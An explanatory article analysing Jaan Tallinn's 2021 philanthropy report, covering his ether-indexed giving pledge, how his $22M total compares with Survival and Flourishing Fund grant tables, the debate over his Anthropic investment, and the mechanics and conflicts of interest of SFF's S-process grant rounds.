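# Jaan Tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview: his giving measured against his pledge

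## The pledge and how it sets a minimum for each year

*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* is a short report that Tallinn posted on 28 April 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety discuss their work. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and became a large funder of AI safety work. He reported making $22M of grants in 2021, when an earlier pledge required him to give at least $14.4M.

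Tallinn was born in 1972. He helped write Kazaa, a file-sharing program of the early 2000s, and similar technology later went into Skype. He sold his Skype shares in 2005, when eBay bought the company, and turned to investing. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) traces his worry about AI to one of those investments, an early stake in the London company DeepMind. In 2021, he also led the first large funding round of the AI company Anthropic, worth $124M. He praised Anthropic's attention to safety but said he was not sure anyone should be doing such work.

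Tallinn mostly funds work on existential risk and AI safety. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm on that scale. Tallinn co-founded two organisations that study existential risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. In a comment under *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024), he told a reader that the top priority should be to "slow down the extinction race". International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reports that by December 2026 he was calling for a moratorium on developing the most advanced models and said he expected human extinction "in a few years" if governments did not regulate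 AI.

Much of his giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", evaluates applications and recommends grants, and donors, mainly Tallinn, supply the money. It started in 2019 with about $2M from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had been making grants out of Tallinn's donations, so the first money was his as well. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and co-founder of the Berkeley charity, set SFF up with Tallinn's support and helped devise its S-process, which turns evaluators' estimates of value into grant amounts. The evaluators change regularly. Tallinn's published priorities guide them, but they sometimes recommend applicants outside those priorities. He therefore leaves much of the choice of recipients to other people, but he decides the total himself, and the pledge applies to that total.

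### The rule

Tallinn made the pledge in 2020. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he told LessWrong readers "for common knowledge" that he had prepared a page on his personal website about his policies as a donor, with a concrete commitment for 2020 to 2024. Each spring from 2021 to 2025, he added the previous year's results to the page and posted a notice of a few sentences on LessWrong. The 2021 report is one of those notices.

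Tallinn stated the commitment in ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain:

commitment for a year = 20,000 × the lowest price of one ether in that year

He counts towards this figure only what he calls endpoint grants, which go to organisations that use the money themselves rather than pass it on. He put the lowest price in 2021 at $718.11, so the minimum for the year was 20,000 × $718.11 = $14,362,200, which he rounded to $14.4M. The $22M he gave was about 53% more than this minimum.

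*Ethereum in 2021*, a page of historical price data, roughly confirms Tallinn's price. It puts the year's low at $730.37, on 1 January, which is $12.26 above his figure. The page lists only one price per day, so it would miss a dip within a day, and Tallinn probably used such a dip. The difference changes the commitment by about $245,000, far too little to matter against a margin of more than $7M.

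What matters much more is that he chose the lowest price at all. Ether had an extraordinary 2021. It passed $4,000 in May and then lost more than half its value, as Fortune (2021) reported that September, when the price was climbing again. It peaked in November and ended the year at about five times its opening price. The same 20,000 ether therefore come to very different sums depending on the price one picks:

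| Price in the formula | One ether in 2021 | 20,000 ether |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, as Tallinn gave it | $718.11 | $14.4M |
| Average of daily closing prices | $2,779 | $55.6M |
| Highest daily price, 8 November | $4,812.09 | $96.2M |

If Tallinn had pledged 20,000 ether at the average price, his $22M would have covered about 40% of the commitment, and less than a quarter at the highest price.

The $22M commitment for 2021 is 20,000 ether at $1,100 each. Ether rose past $1,100 in January, and its lowest daily price in February was $1,369.04, which would have made the commitment about $27.4M. "Comfortably above the minimum" is a fair description of the 2021 result, but it depends on a price that held for only the first days of the year.

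### What the lowest price does for the donor and for grantees

The rule suits a donor like Tallinn, whose fortune was in a volatile asset. He told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency.

If a donor sets aside 20,000 ether on 1 January, those coins will always cover the commitment under Tallinn's rule, leaving tax aside. Even if he sells them all at the year's lowest price, he receives exactly what he owes. The coins might not cover a pledge based on the average price. In 2021, a donor who sold all 20,000 at the lowest price would have raised $14.4M but owed $55.6M.

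The pledge requires even less ether in a year when the price rises. At 2021's average price, a donor could have raised the required $14.4M by selling about 5,200 ether, and the $22M Tallinn actually gave by selling about 7,900. A donor would therefore never have to sell more than the formula's 20,000 ether to meet the pledge, and would usually have to sell less. Reading the pledge as "20,000 ether a year to charity" overstates it, in 2021 by a factor of almost four.

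Kahn describes a gift that Tallinn made directly in cryptocurrency to the London company Faculty AI: 350 ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, then worth about $316,000. Tallinn explained that converting the coins into cash first would have incurred capital gains tax and left him less to give. A recipient might still prefer dollars, because cryptocurrency is harder to account for. Faculty's accountants had to find someone who knew how to book it, and they settled on treating it as an intangible asset, which means that the accounts record a large fall in its price as a charge but do not record a rise.

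The rule only partly helps grantees, who need to know whether they can hire someone next year. It keeps price spikes from raising the commitment, so no charity could plan on the $96M that 20,000 ether was worth at a November 2021 price. But the lowest price of a year isn't certain until the year ends, and until then it can only fall. Ether closed 2021 at $3,682.63, so at the start of 2022 the commitment for that year could still have been as high as about $74M. The price collapsed during 2022, and the commitment ended at $19.9M. In January, grantees could work out the most Tallinn would have to give, but to plan they needed to know the least, which wasn't certain until December.

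Tallinn's commitment rose from 2021 to 2022 because it was tied to ether's lowest price each year, which rose. Ether's average price fell by 29%, so a pledge based on the average would have shrunk from $55.6M to about $39.6M. The rise was partly luck, since ether's 2022 crash stopped above its January 2021 price. A fixed dollar amount would have been more predictable than a pledge tied to either price, but it would not have grown as ether did.

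### Five years of results

Tallinn reported that he had met the commitment in every year of the pledge. The ratios in the last column are computed from his figures.

| Year | Lowest ether price he gave | Commitment | Endpoint grants | Grants ÷ commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none given | about half of the grants | $4.3M | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M | 1.53 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $23M | 1.16 |
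| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M | 1.85 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42M | $51M | 1.21 |

From 2021 to 2024 the four commitments add up to almost exactly $100M, and the grants to $140M.

The figures for 2020, the first year, are consistent with the ether rule but do not establish it. Tallinn wrote that he had beaten that year's minimum "by about 2x", but he gave neither the minimum nor an ether price. Half of the $4.3M he gave is $2.15M, which under the rule implies a lowest price of about $107. That is plausible because ether began 2020 at around $130, according to *Ethereum Price in 2020*. The year's low therefore cannot have been much above $130, nor the commitment much above $2.6M. But a flat minimum of $2M for the first year would fit "about 2x" equally well.

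Tallinn's grants grew fivefold from 2020 to 2021. His minimum also rose sharply, whichever 2020 figure is correct, and it rose nearly sevenfold if that figure was about $2.15M. The minimum rose because ether's price climbed during 2020. Ether's lowest price of 2021, in the first days of the year, was already several times its lowest price of 2020.

Tallinn's margin over his pledge was smallest in 2022, at about $3M, because he gave only $1M more than in 2021 while the commitment rose by $5.5M. Price histories also differ most for that year. One puts the low at $881.96, well under the $993.64 Tallinn used, which would have reduced his commitment to $17.6M. His price was slightly lower than the one in a daily series in 2021 but higher in 2022, so he does not seem to have chosen his price data to keep the commitment small.

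In 2023 Tallinn's grants almost doubled. The minimum set by his pledge rose by only $3.9M, which explains little of the increase, and he gave much more than it required. The largest grants that year, according to a LessWrong reader's ranking, were $2.8M to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, and $1.8M to the team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

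The headline totals for 2022 and 2023 include some administrative costs, and the 2023 total also includes software development. Without these costs, the 2022 total comes to $22.9M, and Tallinn put the 2023 total at $43.2M. For 2024 he reported $51M of grants and listed another $2.0M of overhead and software separately. Including or excluding these costs doesn't change whether he met his pledge in any year.

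### After 2024

The pledge ended with 2024. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn wrote that he would continue giving, but he set no new formula. He had already made over $4M of endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and had promised at least $10M to SFF's round for that year. A LessWrong reader asked whether he had a plan for giving away his money, given how soon he expected powerful AI. He replied that he had none, because his expectations about timing were too uncertain and, even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.

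In February 2026 the newest report on Tallinn's LessWrong profile was still the one on 2024. That means little by itself, since he had always published in April or May, but outsiders have to estimate his 2025 giving from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) announcements. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Tallinn as the only funder, and the amounts for the round's three tracks add up to about $34.3M, more than three times what he had promised. The total also exceeds the roughly $29.5M that the old rule would have required, which is 20,000 times ether's lowest daily price in 2025 ($1,473.41 on 8 April, according to *Ethereum in 2025*). If all of SFF's recommendations for 2025 turned into endpoint grants, that round alone would have met his commitment.

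The 2026 main round was larger again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects it to distribute $63.64M, up from an earlier estimate of $14M to $28M. This total no longer measures Tallinn's giving alone, because Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him as a funder. Tallinn has also promised at least $5M towards a prize for AI companies that begin inspecting one another's security before they release new models.

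His wealth has changed too. Kahn cites a rival magazine's estimate that put it at $900 million in 2019. In November 2026, after Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, Forbes put it at more than $20 billion. A minimum of 20,000 ether, valued at ether's lowest price in 2025, would be about 0.15% of $20 billion.

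## What the $22 million includes and leaves out

Tallinn added two notes to the $22M he reported for 2021. About $1.9M went to organisations that pass donations on, so some of it may not belong in the total, and he left out a large charitable project that he might report later. Neither note casts doubt on whether he met his pledge. But SFF's published grants do not quite match his total, and his notes explain only part of the difference.

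### Endpoint grants and re-granting

The pledge counts a grant only if the recipient uses the money itself. A donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risks, especially AI safety, therefore doesn't count, because the fund's managers pass the money on to people and projects they choose. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) describes 27 grants totaling $1.65M. The smallest was $2,491, for writing a paper or blog post on AI alignment, and the largest was $250,000, for one student's doctorate. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, received $35,000 to test the idea that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same concepts.

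The fund was also asking the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for $1M to $1.5M at the time. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), which covers the second half of the year, lists $1,417,000 from Tallinn to the fund. Bergal writes in *Long-Term Future Fund* that this money came at the end of 2021, together with $2,583,000 from the foundation Open Philanthropy, for a total of $4M. The fund had paid out only about $2.08M between August and December, according to *December 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, so it probably spent most of the new money in 2022 or later.

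A donor who counts a gift to the fund as an endpoint grant counts it before any researcher has received the money. Anyone who then adds the donor's gifts to the fund's grants counts the same dollars twice.

It is not always clear which of the two kinds a grant is. Early in 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $200,000 to David Krueger, an AI researcher who was starting a group at Cambridge. It had agreed with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that the first $120,000 of any SFF money for Krueger would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund instead. SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), which covers the round in the first half of the year, then listed $1M from Tallinn for Krueger's group. This looks like an endpoint grant, but up to $120,000 of it may have gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, a re-granter that was free to spend it on somebody else.

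### The four re-granting bodies

Tallinn named four recipients of the $1.9M: the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, Impetus Grants and "PPF". The EA Infrastructure Fund supports projects that serve the effective altruism community, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Impetus Grants makes quick grants for research into the biology of ageing.

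"PPF" could stand for either of two organisations linked to his 2021 giving. One is the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that accepts donations on behalf of other organisations. It received both of his SFF grants for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The other is the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations to spend later.

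He almost certainly meant the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* names him among the donors who together gave the fund its first $1M, and Hoeijmakers (2021) abbreviated the name to "PPF" in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* at the launch that October. The Players Philanthropy Fund fits the note badly because it took the money for one named organisation and did not choose grantees itself. SFF's tables show several other charities receiving money for a named organisation in the same way, such as Rethink Charity for AI Safety Camp, and Tallinn did not list any of them as re-granters. The amounts don't fit either, because his two grants through the Players Philanthropy Fund total $1.154M, which would leave less than $750,000 of the $1.9M for the other three bodies.

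The Patient Philanthropy Fund is a re-granter that has granted very little so far. It invests donations in a stock index fund until its managers see an extraordinary need or opportunity, which they say may be decades or even centuries away. Until then, they make one small grant a year for practice. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists about $3.25M invested and three grants since 2023, for $2,000, $2,600 and $5,393. Tallinn's 2021 gift is therefore still almost entirely in the stock market, which is a good reason to leave it out of a count of endpoint grants. The gift cannot have been large, because the fund's first $1M came from at least five donors.

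### Stricter counts

Tallinn wrote that some of the $1.9M should probably not count, but that he was far enough above his commitment for it not to matter. He was right, and his giving still exceeds the commitment under much stricter counting than his. The last two rows below use sums computed from SFF's tables.

| What counts | Amount | Amount ÷ commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Tallinn reported | $22M | 1.53 |
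| His total without the $1.9M | $20.1M | 1.40 |
| Only his grants in SFF's H1 and H2 tables | $18.37M | 1.28 |
| The same, without the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund | $15.58M | 1.08 |

The total in the bottom row excludes everything he gave outside SFF's tables and all the money the tables show going to the two funds, and it is still about $1.2M above the minimum.

Both of the lower rows assume that Tallinn made the grants, and made them in 2021. SFF warned that some might fall through if they proved too difficult or slow to arrange. The timing matters more, because the 17 grants in the H2 table make up almost half of the $18.37M. If most of them had been delayed until 2022, the tables alone would not show that he met the pledge in 2021. Bergal said the largest of them came by the end of the year, which is some evidence that they were not delayed.

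### Where the total and the tables disagree

Tallinn's 27 grants in the H1 table total $9.513M, and his 17 grants in the H2 table total $8.859M. That leaves about $3.6M of his $22M unaccounted for. The tables also contain $993,000 from two other donors, which these totals exclude.

Several kinds of grants could account for the $3.6M missing from the tables. Impetus Grants and the Patient Philanthropy Fund are not listed, so their share of the $1.9M must be part of it. SFF published only "most" of its final recommendations. In H1, any recommender (SFF's term for an evaluator) could veto the public endorsement of a grant, though Tallinn might still make it. He also gives independently of SFF, and later said on LessWrong that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on SFF's page of grants. The $3.6M is a much smaller share of the $22M.

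The re-granting figure is harder to explain, because here the tables show more money than Tallinn reported. They list $675,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund in H1 and $1.417M in H2, plus $699,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund in H2. That totals $2.79M for two re-granting bodies, but he reported only $1.9M for all four.

He may have counted grants by payment date, and some of these payments may have fallen in 2022. If so, and if he counted each grant whole, only one combination fits the $1.9M. He named both funds, so the total must include the $699,000 and at least one of the two grants to the Long-Term Future Fund. Adding the $1.417M grant would bring the total to $2.1M, which is too high. Adding the $675,000 grant brings it to $1.37M and leaves a plausible $530,000 or so for Impetus Grants and the Patient Philanthropy Fund.

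On this reading, Tallinn paid the $1.417M in 2022, but Bergal writes that the fund received it at the end of 2021. Both can be true only if Bergal meant that the fund had been promised the grant by then. Moving the grant to 2022 also widens the other gap, because the tables would then account for only $16.96M of the $22M. Late payments of grants from 2020 could make up some of the difference.

A remark from 2025 is also slight evidence against the idea. When Tallinn gave a figure for the first quarter of that year, he excluded 2024 grants that had been "slow to disburse", so at least by then he seems to have kept late payments out of the new year's total.

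He may have understated the re-granting in a note that he considered immaterial. Only his payment dates could settle this, and neither SFF's tables nor his 2021 report lists them. He met his pledge either way, because even if the two funds received the full $2.79M in 2021, subtracting it leaves $19.2M, or 1.34 times the commitment.

### The project he left out

Tallinn also noted that he had left an ongoing "substantial charitable project" out of the 2021 numbers. He did not say what it was. He wrote that he might report it retroactively in 2023 or 2024, and that he would likely do so "if ETH price holds", because SFF's process could not handle such an amount alone.

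Ether's price mattered because it would set Tallinn's next minimum, which at the start of 2022 could still have reached about $74M, four times what the tables show him giving through SFF's two rounds in 2021. To meet it, he would have needed to give tens of millions of dollars elsewhere or count something he had already paid for. The crash in ether's price then greatly reduced the amount he needed.

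*Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* does not mention the project, and neither do his reports for 2023 and 2024. He could have included it in a later total without saying so. The obvious candidate is 2023, when his giving jumped, but the largest donation in a reader's list under that year's report was $2.8M, so a project too big for SFF would have to appear there as several smaller grants. More likely he never needed to count it, in which case $22M understates his 2021 charitable spending by an unknown and possibly large amount.

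Reporting a project retroactively would also have made the pledge harder to check. A donor could leave a large project unreported and later count it toward any year in which he had given too little, and outsiders could not tell that he had originally fallen short. By the totals he published, though, Tallinn had no shortfall.

### Grants and investments

The $22M does not include what Tallinn invested in 2021, even where he invested with AI safety in mind, because an investor receives shares that may later be worth far more than they cost. The main example is the Anthropic round he led. Anthropic (2021) announced it that May and said it would fund research on making large AI systems more reliable and easier to steer. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) lists Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among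 the other investors. Tallinn also took part in the company's next round, which Anthropic says was led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Some people who share Tallinn's worries about AI think he should not have invested in Anthropic. One critic argued to him on LessWrong that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without early money from him and Moskovitz, and that people worried about AI risk would have done better to coordinate against another company trying to build highly capable AI. The critic doubted that the safety work Tallinn had funded made up for the extra competition. An investment also looks like an endorsement, and it can make an investor reluctant to criticise the company in public later.

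Tallinn described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argued that well-known AI founders can raise money easily, so if he had declined to invest, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the company. As he understood it, the founders just did not want investors' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He also gives more as his wealth grows, and he thinks the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares should do well.

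The critic partly conceded the point about money, accepting that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. This is the strongest part of Tallinn's defence, since an investor does little to speed up a company if others would have invested instead. It is much weaker as a defence of his endorsement. A venture capitalist's investment would not have signalled to safety researchers that one of their main funders approved of the company, and Tallinn acknowledged that having "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit at first. He agreed that signalling approval was a real drawback and said it had made him hesitate at the time. He still did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest, though he added that a difference might yet become apparent.

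## How the 2021 grant rounds divided the money

About $18.4M of Tallinn's $22M went to recipients that other people had recommended to him. Two panels of six recommenders, one in each half of 2021, evaluated the applicants through the S-process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains this process only in outline, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who sat on the second-round (H2) panel, described much of the rest in a long account of his experience.

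### From applications to grants

Tallinn chose the recommenders. Mowshowitz writes that Tallinn looked for a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people, and left part of the selection to chance. Four of the six recommenders in the first round (H1) let SFF publish their names: Katja Grace, Oliver Habryka, Ben Hoskin and Adam Marblestone. In the second round (H2), SFF named only three: Habryka again, Beth Barnes and Mowshowitz.

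The H2 recommenders first looked through the applications and declared conflicts of interest. At their first meeting they voted on those conflicts, discussed who would investigate which applicant, and went over the goal of long-term survival and flourishing as the funders understood it. They could ignore late applications and invite new ones. Mowshowitz brought in Emergent Ventures India, a grant programme linked to the economist Tyler Cowen.

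Each recommender then entered three numbers for every applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature between those two points. These defined a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant had already received. The list also included an imaginary applicant called "hold". Money allocated to it went back to the funders for later rounds.

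The recommenders kept revising their numbers through two more long meetings and an optional one. The software highlighted their disagreements, and they voted on which were worth discussing. They locked their numbers late in the last meeting.

The funders decided how much money each recommender controlled by drawing their own curves for the value of deferring to each one. In H2, the most influential recommender directed about twice as much as the least influential, or three times as much counting the money they held back.

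A program then allocated the money $1,000 at a time until it ran out. Each time, it acted for one recommender and gave the money to the applicant for whom the next dollar had the most value on that recommender's curves, counting what the applicant had already received from all recommenders. Afterwards the funders could adjust the amounts and make grants that the process had not recommended. The Casey and Family Foundation's only listed grant in H2 was $500,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. The formula alone would be unlikely to send all of a funder's money to one applicant, so the foundation probably chose this grant itself.

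### A worked example

Suppose there are two recommenders and three applicants, and all the curves are straight lines. Recommender A controls $200,000 and B controls $150,000.

| Applicant | First dollar, according to A | First dollar, according to B | Value falls to zero at | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Y | 2 | 8 | $200,000 | about $117,000 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | $200,000 | about $33,000 |

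All of A's money goes to X. Even after X receives $200,000, A values the next dollar to X at 10 × (1 − 200/400) = 5, more than the 2 A assigns to Y.

B starts with Y. Once Y has $100,000, B values its next dollar at 4, the same as the first dollar to Z. From then on B funds both, at a rate that keeps their values equal. If y and z are the two grants in thousands of dollars, B's money runs out when

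8 × (1 − y/200) = 4 × (1 − z/200), with y + z = 150,

so y is about 117 and z about 33.

X gets the largest grant although B sees no value in it. X would get just as much if B thought it harmful, because B can't enter a number below zero. Multiplying all of A's numbers by 100 would change nothing, since the program compares them only with one another. This helps because the recommenders had no common scale. Mowshowitz thought honest estimates would have differed between applicants by factors of ten or more, but nobody entered such numbers, and people mostly just ranked the applicants.

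If A valued holding money at a steady 6, A would stop funding X at $160,000 and return the other $40,000.

SFF wrote after both rounds that the S-process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone is excited about, and that the process was designed to give recommenders and funders a lot of freedom. The case for this design is that groups tend to vote down unusual projects. For example, Mowshowitz backed the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, and six people could easily have voted that down.

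The drawback is that one enthusiast can fund something the others think is harmful. Mowshowitz strongly objected to a grant for the AI Objectives Institute because he thought its political agenda would do more harm than its research would do good, but the institute still received $485,000.

The H1 veto over public endorsement would at least have let him keep such a grant off SFF's list. H2 started with the same rule, but the recommenders unanimously gave it up because they wanted the list to be complete. Mowshowitz also felt people would read an unused veto as approval.

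SFF has since given broad support some weight. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an artificial recommender that averages everybody's evaluations and has its own money to allocate. This accounted for $82,000 of the $505,000 recommended for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. Most of the rest, $352,000, came from a separate group of recommenders whom SFF had asked to emphasise freedom, so a small group of champions still mattered much more than the average.

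### Large requests, insiders and spare money

Mowshowitz advised charities first to apply, and second to ask for a lot of money. The worked example shows why asking for more helps. Suppose Y persuades B that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, and B still values the first dollar at 8. B's line now falls half as fast, so after $150,000 the next dollar to Y is still worth 5. Y therefore gets all of B's money and Z gets nothing.

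A recommender could counteract this by choosing an extreme curvature, but Mowshowitz considered that a hack and rather dishonest. He regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians, and blamed the default curves and the institute's modest request.

SFF later changed the formula, as Mowshowitz explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). Recommenders could now build a curve from several straight segments, which made it easy to give an applicant's first $100,000 high priority and anything more almost none. Mowshowitz needed this because many applicants that year asked for far more than they had ever spent. He guessed that asking for more still helped applicants a little on average, though it backfired with at least one recommender.

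His complaint about insiders is harder to fix with a formula. People connected to effective altruism were more likely to hear about SFF and to know what would impress its recommenders. The recommenders often knew them, or knew someone who did, and had little time to check anyone else. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much of effective altruism, wrote that most of the H2 money went to organisations with its branding. SFF's table roughly supports this. Five recipients whose money passed through a charity with "effective altruism" in its name got $4.81M, almost exactly half of the $9.61M total. Adding Lightcone, as he did, raises the share to 59%. But some of these groups only used such a charity to receive donations, so the label is weak evidence of whether they deserved the money.

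Some recommenders distrusted an estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a group unfamiliar to them. As Mowshowitz understood the objection, ALLFED had averaged experts' guesses without allowing for the fact that each year without nuclear war is evidence for the lower ones, and had not corrected this when told. He made his own estimate, found the project well worth funding, and suspected that the panel was holding an outsider to an unusually high standard. ALLFED got a large grant, but he thought the dispute, which a panel could not have settled in a few hours, had made it substantially smaller. The group later replied that its model already took the absence of war into account, though it also lowered its estimate after long discussions with him.

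The same shortage of time affected much larger decisions. Mowshowitz wrote that several applicants got six- or seven-figure grants with "remarkably little backing those decisions up". He suggested paying assistants to investigate every applicant before the recommenders started.

Mowshowitz also worried that there was too much money, which he attributed mainly to fortunes made in cryptocurrency. He believed that any recommender who controlled the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it, and that the panel came close to spending everything only because its members liked different projects. Applicants therefore had to be a better use of the money than holding on to it, and how they compared with each other mattered much less.

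Mowshowitz nevertheless had "nothing but praise" for the other recommenders, given the framework they were working in. Recommenders had a reason to bluff because they took turns. If two of them liked a project, either could hide their enthusiasm, leave the other to fund it and keep more money for a different favourite. Mowshowitz saw these opportunities and believed that everyone had been cooperative. He was judging his own panel, but he was so blunt about its decisions that he was probably not just being polite.

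### Conflicts of interest

Two of the named recommenders served in rounds that funded their own projects. Habryka runs Lightcone, and SFF's tables list $1.055M for LessWrong in H1 and $880,000 for Lightcone in H2. Grace runs AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. It received $303,000 in H1, when she was a recommender.

Andrew Critch, who set up SFF and helped devise the S-process, got $898,000 in H1 for his work at the University of California, Berkeley. SFF did not name him as a recommender in either round. Habryka also helped build the process. He said in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Austin Chen, that he "historically built the S-Process" and had worked closely with SFF on it.

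Under the H2 rules, recommenders with a conflict of interest over a project could not give that project money and could join the discussion of it only to answer questions. A participant in an earlier round also recalled policies on disclosure and conflicts of interest.

Mowshowitz had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone because he wrote a lot on LessWrong and had a close friend there, and he thought this had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. But he also pointed out that the ban on funding matters less than one might expect, since a project needs only one champion, who can be any of the other recommenders. Lightcone received $880,000 even though presumably at least two of the six recommenders could not fund it.

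A conflicted recommender could also help a project indirectly. Suppose A in the worked example runs Z. A can't give Z anything, but can give the first $100,000 to Y before funding X. Y fills up sooner, B moves on to Z, and Z's grant rises from about $33,000 to $100,000. Nothing suggests that anyone did this in 2021, but it would be very hard to spot, because A might simply like Y.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Two recommenders in H1 and three in H2 stayed anonymous, so the public can't tell whether they had ties to recipients. SFF lets recommenders publish their own numbers, so Habryka or Grace could show how they rated competing projects. The rule covers only recommenders, but people who design the process can also influence grants through choices such as the default curve. There is no sign that Critch or Habryka chose anything to benefit their own work.

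Tallinn was spending his own money and had the final say over it. He had supported Critch in setting up SFF, so he almost certainly knew about that connection. People who treat an SFF grant as an independent endorsement have more reason to care about it than he did.

### How much money the process could handle

Tallinn expected that he might have to count his unreported project later because SFF's S-process "alone can't handle such amount". Mowshowitz reported that the H2 panel had trouble finding enough good uses for the $9.6M the round allocated, which supports Tallinn's view. To cover the $74M that Tallinn might have owed for 2022, two rounds would each have had to distribute $37M, nearly four times as much as H2, to much the same applicants.

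The program itself could easily have divided $74M, but SFF lacked good applications, and perhaps people with the time to read them. By 2024, Mowshowitz had more than twice as many applications to consider as in 2021 and found them consistently better. He called the result "an embarrassment of riches". The quality had improved partly because, to be sure of a place in the round, an applicant now needed at least $10,000 from one of a separate group of people who could make quick grants in advance.

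Within about three years, SFF went from a shortage of applicants to a shortage of ready cash, and Tallinn noticed the change too. In a comment under his report on 2024, he wrote that SFF funds were "getting ridiculously contested", so SFF was trying out a scheme to help applicants raise money elsewhere. When a LessWrong reader asked why evaluators had been unable to make some grants they wanted to make, he cited liquidity and cryptocurrency prices. He added that the S-process has no hard cutoff, since each extra dollar goes to the next most valuable use.

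SFF's rounds grew after 2022. Its two tables for 2021 list grants totaling about $19.4M from all funders, and the same LessWrong reader put its grants at $16M in 2022 and $41M in 2024. The 2026 main round, which Dustin Moskovitz is helping to fund, is $63.64M, more than six times the size of the 2021 H2 round.

That is close to the sum that seemed out of reach in early 2022, so Tallinn's remark was right about the process at the time, but the limit was not permanent. Recommenders' time may still limit how much the process can handle. For 2026, SFF planned a main track with six recommenders and $10M to $20M, alongside two smaller tracks. If the smaller tracks had three recommenders each, as in 2024, the average recommender was responsible for about $5.3M, compared with $1.6M in H2. Mowshowitz found the time too short in 2021, and in 2024 he compared the job to blitz chess.

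### Grants that might do harm

In a comment on the 2021 report, a reader asked Tallinn what he thought of funding open-source and public-domain software. The reader wrote that such software might make civilisation more resilient but that people could misuse it, for example by training AI on the code. Tallinn replied that he always considers such risks and that they have little to do with software in particular. He said possible side effects can spoil the expected value of "pretty much all longtermist interventions" (projects that aim to improve the distant future) because these often work through several steps of cause and effect.

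If he is right, a funder has to judge each project separately, because staying away from a few risky fields won't avoid the problem. The H2 recommenders tried to do this. They routinely asked whether a grant could backfire, and they debated whether scientific progress and economic growth were good at all if they also brought dangerous AI closer. They decided to treat progress as good, but somewhat less so because of that worry. They all agreed that a project was bad if it particularly advanced artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can.

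Ought, a non-profit, was building a research assistant on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Mowshowitz at first thought the project harmful because he expected it to speed up the routine production of papers much more than original thinking. Others saw it as a test of an idea for making AI safe, in which people split a large task into small pieces and have AI help with each. Mowshowitz remained confused about the project but decided it was probably more good than bad, and stopped trying to talk the others out of funding it.

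Because the curves stop at zero, he could only have objected by talking. He proposed letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see, so that a project's supporter would at least know how much harm the others expected. Without that option, the panel relied on persuasion, and several projects that someone had initially wanted to fund got nothing after others argued that they were harmful.

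## Who received the money

Tallinn's 44 listed grants in 2021 went to 36 recipients, nine of which got almost two thirds of the money. The totals below are the sums of the amounts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed from him in H1 and H2.

| Recipient | Its work in 2021 | H1 | H2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants for work on existential risks | $675,000 | $1,417,000 | $2,092,000 |
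| Alpenglow Group | Advice to British policymakers on extreme risks | $1,013,000 | $885,000 | $1,898,000 |
| LessWrong and Lightcone | The forum, and offices for people working on AI safety | $1,055,000 | $380,000 | $1,435,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Research on preventing extreme suffering, mainly from conflict between AI systems | – | $1,218,000 | $1,218,000 |
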